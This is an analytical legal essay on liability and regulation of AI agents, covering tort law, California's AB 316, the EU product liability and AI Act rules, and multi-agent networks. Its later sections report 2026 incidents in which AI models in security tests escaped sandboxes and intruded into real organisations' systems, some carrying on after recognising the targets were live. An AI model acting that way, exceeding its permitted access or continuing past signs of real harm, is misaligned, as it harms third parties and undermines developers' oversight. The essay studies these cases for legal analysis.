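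Herbosch (2025), in *Liability for AI Agents*, argues from an economic analysis that agents are largely similar to traditional products, so tort law needs refinements, not an overhaul. He compares the difficulty of tracing harm to an AI with medical negligence, where courts have found ways to deal with uncertainty about whether a patient would have recovered with good treatment. Herbosch also distinguishes people who choose to rely on an agent, and could have bought a different product, from people who have no say in that choice, such as a user's neighbour.

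One of Herbosch's refinements is to classify inadequate training data as a manufacturing defect. In American law, a manufacturing defect makes an item differ from its intended design, and the maker is liable however careful it was. For a design defect, the victim often has to prove that a safer design was available, and Herbosch's classification would remove that burden. The classification is awkward because bad data affects every copy of a model, as a bad design does. The victim would also still have to find out what was wrong with the data.

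### California's ban on blaming the AI

Since January 2026, California's AB 316 has barred defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in their defence that the AI autonomously caused the harm. The statute defines AI much as the EU's AI Act does.

Under AB 316, the company could not argue that it bears no responsibility because the agent turned off the boiler by itself. But the law doesn't make anyone liable. The neighbour would still have to prove his case, and the company could still argue that it did not cause the injury, that the injury was unforeseeable, or that someone else was partly at fault, for example because the woman had dismissed a frost warning.

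The forbidden argument is hard to separate from the permitted ones, because a company that calls an injury unforeseeable will often give the agent's autonomy as the reason. Courts will probably allow evidence about how the agent behaved but refuse to treat its independence as an excuse. The statute may not change many results, since Air Canada made a similar argument and lost even though no such statute applied, but it saves victims from having to fight over the point.

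### The EU's new product liability rules

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. The original 1985 directive continues to cover those placed on the market earlier. Under both, a victim must prove that the product was defective, that they suffered damage and that the defect caused it, but not that the manufacturer was careless.

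The revised directive expressly counts software as a product, whether it runs on the buyer's device or on a distant server. The main exception is free and open-source software supplied outside any commercial activity. The rules cover both fixed scripts and AI agents, so nobody has to decide whether the software infers anything.

Only individuals can claim, and only for death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property not used exclusively for work, or the loss of data not used for work. If the heating agent had been sold in an EU country after the start date, the neighbour could claim for his wrist and his carpet. A family could claim if a personal agent told to "tidy up" had destroyed its photographs. The firm with the invoices could not claim, because it is a company and has lost only money.

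A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts must consider the product's foreseeable uses and any ability it has to learn after sale. According to the directive's recitals, a manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour should remain liable for the harm that behaviour causes. This answers the unforeseeability argument more directly than negligence law does.

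However, people don't expect an agent to understand every instruction. Suppose a heating agent causes fewer burst pipes than human owners do, but occasionally makes an error that no human would. The manufacturer could argue that the agent is safer than a human owner. The neighbour could reply that nobody expects a heating system to turn itself off in a frost. The directive doesn't specify whether to judge the agent against human owners or against what people expect of a heating system. The neighbour's best evidence would be that the agent had no minimum temperature, a cheap safeguard that any buyer would take for granted.

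Under the directive, a manufacturer can normally escape liability by showing that the defect probably did not exist when the product went on the market, but not if the defect comes from software, an update or a missing safety update within its control. Anyone else who substantially modifies the product outside the manufacturer's control takes on the manufacturer's liability. An agent's provider can usually still update the agent after sale, so the provider would struggle to escape liability by arguing that a new model introduced the defect.

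Manufacturers keep a defence for defects that nobody could have discovered with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time, though member states may remove it in some circumstances. Manufacturers are likely to use this defence to raise the unforeseeability argument again. It is hard to establish because they must show that nobody could have discovered the defect, not just that their own engineers didn't know about it.

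A victim who presents a plausible case can ask the court to order the company to disclose relevant evidence, with protection for trade secrets. For an agent, that would include the log of its tool calls. The directive also sets out several presumptions that favor the victim, each of which the company can try to rebut.

| What the victim shows | What the court presumes |
|---|---|
| The company failed to disclose the evidence that the court ordered | The product was defective |
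| The product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of damage | The product was defective |
| The product obviously malfunctioned in normal use | The product was defective |
| The product was defective and the damage is typical of that defect | The defect caused the damage |
| Proof is excessively difficult, for example because the product is complex, but a defect or a causal link is likely | The defect, the causal link or both |

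The last presumption will probably matter most for agents, because even their developers often can't explain a particular choice. Under the directive's presumption about safety rules, breaching one of the AI Act's safety requirements could help prove a defect. That presumption will be of limited use at first, because the act's postponed duties for high-risk systems don't apply yet.

The European Commission proposed a separate directive to help people who claim that someone was at fault for harm from AI, but withdrew it in 2025. Contracts and national law therefore still govern purely financial losses.

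### The cleaning company's £1,200, paid twice

The script pays the cleaning company's duplicate bill because the invoice number is new. Suppose the agent also pays the duplicate on one run, because it interprets the bill as a charge for the following week's work.

| Question | Script | Agent |
|---|---|---|
| Whose payment was it? | The firm's | The firm's |
| Can the firm reclaim the money from the cleaning company? | Yes | Probably |
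| Can it recover from the software's supplier? | Perhaps, if the supplier should have checked for more than the invoice number | Perhaps, but carelessness is harder to prove |
| Does the revised Product Liability Directive help? | No | No |
| Can the supplier say that the software acted alone? | No court is likely to accept it | No court is likely to accept it, and AB 316 forbids it in California |

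The easiest remedy is to ask for the money back. English courts have allowed people to recover mistaken payments since the nineteenth century, even if the payer was careless. The mistake is easy to identify with the script, because a manager approved the second bill without noticing that it was a duplicate, but with the agent, perhaps nobody at the firm had any belief about that bill. A court would probably find it enough that the clerk expected the agent to pay only what the firm owed, since otherwise the cleaning company would keep £1,200 just because its customer had automated its payments.

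If the cleaning company has gone out of business, the firm may try to recover the money from its software supplier. If the script made the second payment, a test will reproduce it. The dispute is then about whether the supplier should have written a better rule, and the specification may settle this. If the firm asked only for a check on invoice numbers, it received what it ordered.

No specification defines how the agent should recognise a disguised duplicate bill. A tester might run the same two bills 100 times and find that the agent pays both in three runs. The firm would have to persuade a court that a careful supplier would have achieved an error rate below 3%, and there is no accepted standard for this. The error rate of a competent bookkeeper would be a sensible starting point. The supplier's contract may also limit what the firm can recover.

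The results differ most if the agent does more than pay. It might first ask the cleaning company whether the second bill is for another week, and the company might say no but offer an extra clean for the same price. If the agent accepts, the firm probably has a contract for that clean and owes the second £1,200. The script could not have agreed to this, because it can only send money.

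## Responsibility when agents act through other agents

The cleaning company might use its own agent to answer the invoice agent's question. Several agents that pass tasks and information to one another form an agent network, and different firms may run them. A mistake in one company's software can then cause a loss through another company's software, even if the two companies have never dealt with each other.

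### One provider or several

Some networks have a single provider. A software company might split the invoice agent into one agent that reads bills, another that compares them with purchase orders, a third that writes emails and a fourth that directs the others, though the clerk would see only one product. Engineers call this coordination of agents orchestration. According to Hacker and Holweg, it includes breaking a job into smaller tasks, choosing an agent for each, keeping a shared memory, settling conflicts between agents and having a reviewing agent check the work.

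Responsibility is fairly clear in such a network, because the software company chose all the parts, can read every log and can test the whole network before selling it. For high-risk uses, the European Commission's draft guidelines would also treat the linked agents as one system.

Networks of agents that cross company boundaries are harder to regulate. *Operationalizing the EU AI Act for Multi-Agent AI Systems*, Nugteren's policy brief for the Canadian research institute Mila, focuses on these networks because no single company can see everything that happens in them.

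Two protocols (shared rules for exchanging messages) make networks of agents easier to build. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic introduced in 2024, gives agents a standard way to connect to tools and data, such as a mailbox or an accounting program. Google's Agent2Agent Protocol (A2A) lets agents from different companies send each other tasks and return the results.

*Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint et al., 2026) points out that current protocols can establish that an agent exists and has technical permission to act, but not who is legally responsible for it or whether anyone validly gave it authority. For example, a payment agent might verify that an invoice agent has valid access to a firm's account without knowing that the firm forbids that agent to change bank details.

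### How a fraudster's email becomes a verified account

Suppose the firm stops phoning suppliers about new bank details and has its invoice agent check them with the suppliers' agents instead. An email that seems to come from the haulier gives a new account number. The invoice agent forwards the email to the haulier's agent and asks whether the new number is right.

The haulier's agent answers customers' questions but can't see the haulier's bank records. It searches the messages it can read, finds the forwarded email with the haulier's name on it, and replies that the number matches the haulier's notice. The invoice agent marks the account as "confirmed by supplier" and instructs the payment agent to pay £5,000, giving the account's status as "verified". The money goes to the fraudster within seconds.

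The haulier's agent added no information, because its only source was the email it was supposed to check. But its reply looks like independent confirmation, and each later message leaves out more of the history. The payment agent receives only the word "verified", so it has no reason to stop.

| Step | Provider | Deployer | Who holds the record |
|---|---|---|---|
| The invoice agent forwards the email | The software company that built the invoice agent | The firm | The firm, or the software company if it hosts the agent |
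| The haulier's agent replies that the number matches | The haulier's software supplier | The haulier | The haulier or its supplier. The firm has only the reply |
| The invoice agent marks the account as confirmed | The software company | The firm | The firm or the software company |
| The payment agent sends the money | The payment company | The firm or the payment company | The payment company, whose log doesn't show how anyone verified the account |

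Whoever controls the payment agent's use is its deployer. If the firm bought the agent and set its limits, it is the deployer. If the firm only sends the agent instructions, as it would to a bank, the payment company is probably both provider and deployer. The companies that trained the underlying models are also involved. If the invoice agent and the haulier's agent run on the same model, they may make the same mistakes, so the second agent's check is less valuable.

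The most useful evidence is in the haulier's log, which would show that its agent never looked at a bank record. The haulier has little reason to share the log, because it still wants its £5,000 and the log might suggest that its own agent helped cause the loss. The firm could argue that the agent's reply counts as the haulier's own statement, since the law generally attributes what software does to whoever uses it. A court would then have to decide whether "matches our notice" meant "this is our account". The firm couldn't use the EU's product liability rules, which protect only individuals.

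Gardhouse and colleagues call this a "many hands" problem. They argue that the AI Act relies on companies disclosing information to one another, and that disclosure is not enough when responsibility is spread so widely.

### What Article 25 requires

Article 25 of the EU AI Act assigns duties along the supply chain of a high-risk system. According to the consolidated text on the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 25* page, a company becomes the provider of a high-risk system if it puts its own name on the system, substantially modifies it, or makes an ordinary system high-risk by changing its purpose.

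The firm could do this without noticing, for example by regularly asking the invoice agent whether self-employed builders were likely to pay. It might then have to show the accuracy and data quality of software another company built.

Article 25(2) is meant to help a company in this position. The original provider stops being the provider of that specific system, but must cooperate closely with the new one. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) amended the paragraph in July to spell out what this cooperation includes, where relevant:

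- technical documentation that is sufficient to assess compliance
- information about known limitations and ways the system fails
- targeted technical access, including for testing and validation.

The original provider does not have to provide any of this if it has "clearly specified" that customers must not turn its system into a high-risk one. That is fair to a software company whose customer ignored its conditions, but it also gives every maker of a general office agent a reason to add such a statement. A firm that then turned the agent into a high-risk system would have all the duties of a provider but no right to the documents it needs to meet them. The exception may discourage firms from misusing agents in this way, but only if the employees who use the agents have been told about it.

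The exception is also badly drafted. Its wording is "this paragraph shall not apply", but the same paragraph also ends the original provider's status. Read literally, the exception would let that status continue for a software company that ruled out high-risk uses. A court would probably read it as removing only the duty to cooperate, because the rest of the exception's wording refers to that duty.

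Before the amendment, Hacker and Holweg identified another gap in Article 25(2), which doesn't bind providers of general-purpose models even though they hold much of the information about training data that a new provider would need. Hacker and Holweg proposed extending the duty to these providers, but the amended paragraph still covers only the provider of the original AI system.

Article 25(4) partly fills this gap. The provider of a high-risk system and the companies that supply its models, tools or services must agree in writing on the information, technical access and help that the provider needs. Suppliers of free and open-source components are exempt, unless the component is a general-purpose model. A&O Shearman's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) advises companies to review their contracts for this reason. The parties still have to negotiate the terms, and a small software company has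 little influence over a large AI developer.

A provider also needs to know its suppliers in advance to make written agreements with them. Suppose a recruitment agent asks a university's agent to confirm an applicant's degree. The university arguably supplies a service that a high-risk system uses, so Article 25(4) might require a written agreement with it. That is impractical if the recruitment agent contacts 50 universities in an afternoon. Treating the university as a source of information would be more natural, but then Article 25 would not cover mistakes by the university's agent.

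Article 25 would not apply to the haulier's £5,000 at all, because paying a company's bills isn't a high-risk use.

### Split monitoring and split reports

Article 72(2) requires providers of high-risk systems to analyse, where relevant, how their systems interact with other AI systems after sale. Nugteren welcomes this but notes that each provider sees only its own part of an interaction and has no established way to share what it finds.

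Reports to regulators are fragmented. Providers of the most advanced models report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office, while providers of high-risk systems report to national authorities. If three companies' agents cause harm together, each company can report only what is in its own logs.

With some exceptions, the Omnibus makes the AI Office the sole supervisor of AI systems built on a general-purpose model from the same company or group. The Office would therefore normally supervise a personal assistant built on its developer's own model, while a national authority would supervise an agent built on another company's model. If the two agents caused harm together, each regulator might have only part of the evidence.

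### What the code of practice covers

The EU's general-purpose AI code of practice, published in 2025, is a voluntary way for model providers to show that they comply with the AI Act. According to the European Commission, its safety and security part is relevant only to the few companies with the most advanced models. Its drafters assumed there would be about 5 to 15 such companies.

Nugteren reports that the code lists miscoordination and collusion among the tendencies that these companies must evaluate in their models. Miscoordination is when agents with compatible goals fail to work together. For example, two agents might each pay the same bill because neither checked with the other. Collusion is when agents coordinate at other people's expense. Hauliers' pricing agents, for example, might keep rates high, as the German petrol stations' software did. The code's safety measures also include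 techniques for making groups of agents safe.

Nugteren objects that testing one model's tendencies can't reveal problems that arise only when models interact. This is true if the provider tests the model alone, but the provider could also put several models in a simulated market and see whether prices rise. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* gives some support to this approach because it asks providers to consider the software that others may foreseeably build their models into, although no provider could test every combination.

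The code's narrow scope is a bigger limitation. It addresses large-scale risks from a few models, so it has little to do with a misdirected £5,000 and doesn't cover networks of agents running on small models.

### Experiments on groups of agents

Finding the agent that caused a failure can be difficult even with complete records. Nugteren cites a 2025 study by Zhang and colleagues, in which human experts read the logs of tasks that groups of agents had failed and marked the agent and step responsible for each failure. This took them more than 30 hours and several rounds of discussion, and they marked 15–30% of cases as uncertain. Leading AI models given the same problem identified the right agent 53.5% of the time and the right step only 14.2% of the time.

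Newer models would probably do better, but the experts' uncertainty matters more for the law, because a court would rely on similar experts. A wrong payment should be easier to trace than many of these failures, since an investigator can search for the first message that contains the fraudster's account number. But she would need the logs of all the companies involved, because the payment company's log would show only a verified account.

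*Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models* (Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt, 2024) shows that testing each model separately isn't enough, because two models can each pass a safety test and still be dangerous together. In one experiment, Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus and Meta's Llama 2 70B together produced vulnerable software in 43% of cases, compared with under 3% when the models worked separately. The study concerns people who deliberately combine models to cause harm, so the 43% is not an estimate of how often ordinary networks fail by accident.

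Conventional programs can also interact badly. In the "flash crash" of May 2010, one large sell order set off a chain reaction among automated trading programs that briefly erased nearly $1 trillion in market value. Nugteren notes that no individual program had malfunctioned. Networks of AI agents add a difficulty because the agents exchange claims in ordinary language, such as "confirmed by supplier", as well as prices and quantities.

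### Duties on whoever coordinates the agents

One remedy would be to regulate the company whose agent directs the others. Hacker and Holweg consider an "Article 25 for agents" that would apply to "base agents", general-purpose agents that other companies build into many products. Whoever turned a model into such an agent would become its provider, with duties similar to those of a model provider. These duties would cover the safe use of tools, limits on autonomy and errors that spread over several steps.

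They give several arguments for this. An agent that directs many others can spread a mistake further than a single agent can, and dealing with the risk once is cheaper than having every customer assess it. A base agent might also run on a model too small to fall under the rules on general-purpose models. A coding agent that installed security updates on laptops around the world could do great damage, although that use isn't on the AI Act's high-risk list.

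Even so, Hacker and Holweg would not introduce such rules yet. They argue that most of the risk comes from the underlying model, whose provider already has duties, and that another layer of rules would burden small companies. In April 2026 they called base agents more theoretical than empirical. That claim is less convincing now that millions of people use general-purpose agents. However, the developers of some of these agents, such as OpenAI, also train the underlying model, so they already have duties as its provider.

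The proposal probably wouldn't cover the invoice agent, which has one narrow job. The software company that built it can't control the haulier's agent, only what its own agent accepts as proof. A more useful duty would be to keep important facts labelled with their source. The payment instruction would then carry the words "account number from an email, no other source" instead of "verified", and the harness could refuse to pay.

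American law may already make a firm responsible for the agents that its own agent chooses. Gabison and Xian (2025), in *Inherent and emergent liability issues in LLM-based agentic systems*, explain that a principal can be liable for carelessly selecting or supervising an agent. When an AI agent picks other agents, Gabison and Xian expect liability to depend on whether the principal supervised it properly. This liability would help outsiders whom the agents harm, but not a firm that lost its own money.

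### Joint tests and shared logs

Nugteren wants responsibility to depend on what each company can see. Model providers would document how their models behave around other agents and state clearly what they haven't tested. The providers and deployers of finished systems, who know how people use them, would do most of the testing. They would check how the systems handle conflicting instructions, competitive pressure and partners with different goals, sometimes in joint trials with other companies.

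The invoice agent's provider could easily test what happens when a supplier's agent repeats the claim it was asked to check instead of checking it. That test might well have prevented the £5,000 loss. The weakness of Nugteren's principle is that a company could reduce its responsibility by arranging to see less. For example, a payment company that stores only the word "verified" knows very little about the accounts it pays.

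The testing proposals cover only high-risk systems and general-purpose models, so they would miss many ordinary agents. Nugteren therefore suggests that the Commission consider adding agents above a certain level of autonomy or capability to the high-risk list. The Commission would look at whether an agent can start tasks on its own and how sensitive its tools are. The invoice agent might then qualify because it can make payments, which would bring a small firm's bookkeeping under rules written for recruitment and credit scoring.

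Nugteren also calls for standard logs, more detailed where the risk is greater, that would let investigators reconstruct what happened between agents. Companies would investigate incidents together, and users and researchers could report suspected failures.

Sharing logs could expose private emails, prices and trade secrets, and Hacker and Holweg warn that recording every step would take enormous amounts of storage and energy. A system that needs less of both would give each transaction a reference number that every agent involved had to record. Each company would keep its own log and hand over only the relevant entries after a loss. Nugteren sees a risk that agents will stop communicating in readable text. Logs would then be of little use, so a regulator might also require plain language for any message that leads to a payment.

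### Registering agents

Other proposals treat agent identification as a basic part of the legal system, like the company registers that let people find out whom they are dealing with. Kolt (2026) argues that governing agents will require new technical and legal infrastructure. The legal scholar Gillian Hadfield argues for registering and identifying agents, and Nugteren wants each agent to carry an identifier that other systems can verify.

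Blycha and colleagues propose a more ambitious scheme that would register every AI system as a legal object tied to an identified person or company, and use software to check the legal conditions on each act as the agent performs it. They consider such infrastructure a precondition for any legal and economic system that includes both people and autonomous machines. That is an exaggeration, since a Canadian tribunal held Air Canada responsible for its chatbot without a register.

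A register would help if the fraudster had set up a fake agent in the haulier's name, because the invoice agent could detect that the fake had no link to the haulier. But in the example the haulier's agent is genuine, so the register would correctly identify the company behind the false confirmation, and the firm would still pay the wrong account.

It is also unclear what to register when a coordinating agent can start dozens of copies that each exist for a few minutes. Registering the responsible company and numbering each run seems more practical than registering every copy. Criminals won't register, so registration would protect people only if honest businesses refused to deal with unregistered agents, which could exclude small suppliers.

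### Whether contracts already do this

Businesses could object that they don't need new rules because they can divide these risks by contract. The firm already has contracts with the haulier, the payment company and the supplier of its invoice agent. The haulage contract could provide that an agent's message is never enough to change bank details, and that a customer who pays a new account without phoning bears the loss. That clause would settle the dispute over the £5,000 faster than anything in the AI Act. Another could require both sides to keep their agents' logs for a year.

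Gabison and Xian accept that contracts may be the best way to allocate such risks, but argue legislators and courts must first clarify who has which rights and liabilities. The firm can't easily judge what a clause about false confirmations is worth if it doesn't know who would bear the loss without it. Article 25(4) takes a middle course, requiring a contract for high-risk systems but leaving its terms to the parties. The AI Office may publish voluntary model terms free of charge, and firms could adapt these for agents that aren't high-risk.

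Contracts are less useful where the companies have no relationship. The firm has no contract with the supplier of the haulier's agent, and two agents that connect through A2A may belong to businesses that have never heard of each other.

Contracts between businesses do little for people who aren't party to them. If a university's agent wrongly tells an employer's agent that it has no record of an applicant's degree, the applicant may lose the job and have no contract with either agent's provider. EU privacy law may entitle her to an explanation from the employer, but the employer's log would show only that the university's agent had found no match.

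## Whether the difference justifies separate rules

Gaps like the one facing that applicant lead some lawyers to call for rules written specially for agents. Their case amounts to an argument with four premises:

1. An agent chooses its means while it is running.
2. Its maker therefore cannot list its acts in advance.
3. Existing duties depend on such a list.
4. General law, including liability, does not fill the gap.

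The conclusion is that agents need duties of their own. Most writers defend only part of the argument for this, and the list leaves out a step. A legislator could fill a gap with a rule for all software, so anyone who wants separate rules must also show why they should apply only to agents.

### Choosing the means while running

In *Governing AI Agents*, Kolt (2025) imagines a user who tells an agent to make $1 million on an online retail platform within a few months, starting with $100,000. The user does not specify the platform, the goods, whether the agent may hire help, or when it should report back, so the agent has to decide these things as it goes.

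Better evidence came by accident. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes how the company's models gained access to real organisations' computers during security exercises. The trade news site SecurityBrief reports that three models responded differently to signs that the targets were real. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that it had reached live systems and carried on. Mythos 5 considered that it might be on the open internet, but continued on the assumption that it was still in a simulation. A newer research model stopped. The exercises were not identical, so the comparison is loose, but no engineer had written any of the three responses into a program.

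The best objection to separate rules is that conventional software also chooses how to reach a goal while it runs. A satnav works out a route around this morning's roadworks that nobody at the company wrote down, yet few people think satnavs need their own law.

But a satnav can only choose among roads and display its choice. An agent told to get someone to the dentist on time might book a taxi, move the appointment or email the dentist to say the patient will be late. The premise is true, then, but it also describes some conventional software. Agents differ because they can use so many kinds of means, and that range depends on the tools a developer connects.

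### Whether a maker can list an agent's acts

Kolt expects agents to take unpredictable actions, often because a task is unfamiliar and the agent isn't competent to do it. Some agents can also create other agents to help them, as an early program called AutoGPT did. Software that the maker never configured then takes some of the actions.

Desai and Riedl reply to Kolt directly. They argue that an agent can reach other programs only through their fixed interfaces, and that a language model has no information about an outside tool unless somebody supplies it. The developer usually does so in the agent's standing instructions and so, on this view, already has a list of the tools the agent can use.

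The businesses that AI agents deal with have their own checks. In Desai and Riedl's example, a historian tells her agent to acquire anything on an obscure theory and forgets to set a maximum price. Two sellers' pricing programs have been reacting to each other, and the cheapest copy of one book now costs $24 million, much as happened to a book about flies on Amazon in 2011. The agent tries to buy the copy, but the historian's credit card company declines the payment. Desai and Riedl add that shops can refuse orders from a company's agents if those agents cause too many returns and disputed payments.

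Such checks would not stop a mistake within Marla's credit limit, just as the bank would not stop the haulier's £5,000.

A list of tools also helps little if it includes one as broad as an unrestricted web browser. Desai and Riedl themselves mention OpenClaw, a popular agent that can run any command its user could type, including commands that delete files.

Even a good list of an AI system's tools can be wrong about what those tools can reach. In one case, Anthropic told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected it to the open internet.

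A maker can list everything an agent might do if the agent has only a few narrow tools, but general tools make such a list impossible. This somewhat weakens the case for separate rules, because the unpredictability is partly a design choice. A regulator could ask the maker of an invoice agent why the agent needs to run arbitrary commands.

### What existing duties assume

Gardhouse and colleagues give the strongest support for the claim that existing duties depend on knowing an agent's acts in advance. They argue that the EU's AI Act regulates "artifacts", meaning separate models and systems whose risks are identifiable at a fixed time. The provider determines the risk class before sale, so if a customer later connects the agent to a new tool, the risk may rise while the duties stay the same. The companies that make those tools are often neither model providers nor system providers under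 the Act, which reaches them mainly through other companies' contracts.

Regulators also monitor agents only occasionally, largely through documents that companies file before sale or update at intervals. A report on the invoice agent could be accurate in January and badly out of date by March if the firm connected the agent to its payroll in between.

Gardhouse and colleagues cite a 2023 study in which experts tried to classify 106 uses of AI under the Act's risk categories and could not conclusively place nearly 40% of them. This is weaker support for the argument than it appears, because the study was done before agents were common and so suggests that the categories are hard to apply to ordinary AI as well.

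Many duties, however, do not require a list of what an AI system might do. A company can keep logs, report a serious accident or maintain a stop switch without predicting its software's actions. Controls on automated trading likewise cap the size of orders without anyone having to forecast them. The Act's risk classes and assessment before sale do depend on such predictions, and they matter a great deal because they determine who bears the strictest duties.

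Gardhouse and colleagues do not conclude that agents need their own code. They describe the problem as one of "regulatory fit" rather than scope, and say that redrafting alone won't solve it, because regulators lack staff. The EU's AI Office reportedly had 125 staff in late 2025, against a target of 140, for all its work. The same staff would have to oversee any new duties for agents. METR, a private organisation that tests advanced models mainly for the risks they pose as agents, employs 30 people for that work alone. It pays technical staff $200,000 to $340,000, while senior technical posts at the AI Office pay $52,000 to $109,000.

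### The case for relying on general law

*Law Proofing the Future* (Dickinson, 2026) argues that the general law of contract, property, civil wrongs and crime can already deal with AI, because fraud remains fraud whatever tool the fraudster uses. Dickinson describes a cycle in which people marvel at an invention, come to fear it and then legislate, with examples from the printing press to the lift. Dickinson concludes that legal change should be "rare, modest, and general", because legislators can't gather the detailed and changing knowledge they would need, large companies shape the rules meant to restrain them, and agencies seldom update their rules.

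European experience gives Dickinson some support. The EU postponed its high-risk duties before they applied, and Gardhouse and colleagues report concerns that leading American companies had privileged access to the drafting of the code of practice for general-purpose models. Lifts are an awkward example for Dickinson because many countries still have separate safety standards and inspections for them, and few passengers would prefer to rely on suing the owner after an accident.

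Many laws make liability depend on what a person intended. Software has no intentions of the human kind, so a company might escape liability by letting software do the work. *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions* (Ayres and Balkin, 2024) proposes two remedies. Where a law requires intention, courts would presume that an AI program intended the reasonable and foreseeable consequences of its actions. The people and companies behind the program would also have to meet objective standards, such as reasonable care, regardless of what they intended.

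Ayres and Balkin use defamation as an example. In the United States, a public figure who sues over a false statement must prove that the speaker knew it was false or recklessly ignored the possibility. The law requires this so that fear of lawsuits doesn't silence people. A language model has no such fear, so Ayres and Balkin see no reason to give its maker the same protection. They would ask whether the maker took reasonable care in choosing the training data, filtering the output and testing the model. In general, they argue, nobody should owe less care because they used an AI agent in place of a person.

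This works well for the invoice agent. If a bookkeeper would have been careless to send £5,000 to an unconfirmed account, the firm should not be better off for replacing her with software. Herbosch reaches a compatible result, but through targeted changes to liability law and without a special regime.

Kolt doubts that agents should be left to general law, partly because penalties don't deter software as they deter people, though the law can still penalize the company behind it. A stronger objection is that a principal's liability for an agent's wrongs often depends on how much control the principal had, so a company might reduce its liability by supervising its software less. Kolt would divide liability according to who could have prevented the harm and who can pay for it. Kolt also doubts that liability should stop at foreseeable harm when agents behave so unpredictably.

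Kolt's strongest point is about information. A court can apply Ayres and Balkin's standard only if the victim knows whose agent caused the harm and can find out what it did. Kolt therefore wants agents to carry identifiers and keep logs. Companies have volunteered little information. AI Frontiers' *The Challenges of Governing AI Agents* (2025) cites a database of 67 agents in which fewer than 20% of developers had disclosed a formal safety policy and fewer than 10% had reported an outside safety evaluation.

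### The agents that left their tests in 2026

In 2026, agents from three leading developers reached external computer systems during security tests, which was the hardest case so far for general law. In such tests, a developer typically asks a model to break into computers set up for the purpose, to learn what it could do if someone misused it.

On 16 July, Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, detected an intruder in its live systems. It rebuilt the affected machines, hired investigators and told the police. It could tell that an autonomous agent was responsible, but not whose it was. According to Cameron's *The five-day gap*, OpenAI announced on 21 July that its own models were responsible. They had broken out of an isolated test environment. Fortune (2026) reports that they reached internal datasets and credentials, and that OpenAI had deliberately removed or reduced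 their guardrails for the test.

Anthropic then reviewed more than 141,000 of its own test runs and found the three incidents already mentioned, the earliest from April, and contacted the organisations, according to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026). Google followed in September. *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026) reports that a Gemini model had entered three real companies' systems, treating them as part of its test.

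An agent that pays bills is very different from a model told to attack computers with its safeguards turned off, but both raise the same legal question of who is responsible for an act that no person chose.

Criminal law is difficult to apply when an AI system acts on its own. Mishcon de Reya's *OpenAI's autonomous AI intrusion into Hugging Face* concludes that the reported conduct would probably be illegal under the US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act if a human had done it. But the act requires intent, and nobody at OpenAI directed the models to enter Hugging Face. Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish (2026), in *AI Gone Rogue*, ask whether a company can be liable when the "actor" is an agent. The same difficulty arises in British law. HSF Kramer's *When an AI agent escapes the sandbox* (2026) explains that the basic offence of computer misuse requires a person who intends to secure access to a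 program or data.

In 1988 Robert Morris, a graduate student, released a self-copying program that disabled thousands of computers. An American appeals court held that intending the program to enter computers without permission was enough to convict him, even though he had not meant to do damage. His program was conventional software, and his intention to gain access was easy to establish. The people who started the 2026 tests, by contrast, apparently intended access only to the test machines.

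Gervais and Nay (2026), in *The Phantom Agent*, think that courts can handle such cases. As the law firm Jones Walker summarises their argument, intent in law has always been a practical concept, which courts infer from conduct and attribute even to corporations, which have no minds. On this view, a court could treat an agent's persistent efforts to get into a system as evidence of intent. But a company's intent normally comes from a human employee, and here no employee intended the agent to get in. Ayres and Balkin's test of reasonable care would be fairer, but judges can't easily treat carelessness as enough under a criminal statute that requires someone to act "intentionally".

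The gap therefore looks real, and a legislator would have to close it. Mishcon de Reya suggests asking whether it should be a crime to negligently or recklessly release a system that can cause real cyber harm. Dickinson uses the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act as a case study in the dangers of laws written for one technology, and might reply that the gap lies in such a law. The new offence wouldn't have to mention agents, and could also apply to a student who carelessly let a conventional worm escape.

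Britain's law on automated vehicles, cited by the think tank interface, is a precedent for a narrower rule. Under the Automated Vehicles Act 2024, the person in the driving seat is not guilty of most offences arising from how the car drives itself, and an authorised company is responsible for how the car drives. Parliament legislated separately because the old offences were written for human drivers, much as computer crime offences are written for human intruders.

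Civil law handles such cases better. Independent Tribune's *When AI goes rogue* reports that lawsuits would most likely allege negligence, and that repeated incidents would make the harm easier to foresee. After July, no large developer could plausibly claim that nobody had thought a test agent might get out. A victim might still recover little, because English and American courts restrict negligence claims for purely financial loss, which may include the cost of investigators and new passwords.

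Finding the defendant was harder than showing fault. Hugging Face learned who was responsible because OpenAI disclosed it. Anthropic discovered its earliest incident about three months after it happened, and only because OpenAI's announcement prompted it to look. Liability can't deter much if neither the victim nor the developer knows what happened. These incidents are a stronger argument for duties to keep logs and report incidents than for any change to the law of damages.

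The incidents also expose a weakness in regulating only how people use AI. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman, 2025) describes how the UK government decided in 2022 to "regulate the use of AI rather than the technology itself", through existing regulators. These tests involved only a developer and its model, with no customer and no use in the ordinary sense. Ritchie and colleagues propose a flexible regulator for the most advanced AI development and updated legal frameworks for agents.

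Governments can stretch old powers to cover new risks, but the results may be crude. Writing in Lawfare, Klonick warns against concluding from the Hugging Face incident simply that "we need regulation", and notes that in June the American government had already used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its most advanced models from public use. Klonick cites Alan Rozenshtein's argument that these controls already work as a kill switch for advanced models and raise serious due process problems. A law written for the purpose could at least state when the government may use such a switch and how a company can appeal.

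### Whether EU powers reach an unreleased model

The European Commission denies that there is a gap. Soares reports that in September, after Anthropic's chief executive called for a slowdown in AI development, a spokesperson said the EU had "everything in place" to enforce security safeguards. The Commission argues that the AI Act requires providers of the most advanced models to assess and reduce systemic risks, including loss of control, from the start of a model's main training run until its retirement. Since August, the AI Office has also been able to ask providers to restrict, withdraw or recall a model.

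Gianmarco Gori, a legal researcher in Brussels, told Soares that there is no clear consensus on how these powers apply to models still in testing. The Act is product legislation built around "placing on the market" and "putting into service", and a regulator can't usefully recall a model that no customer has received.

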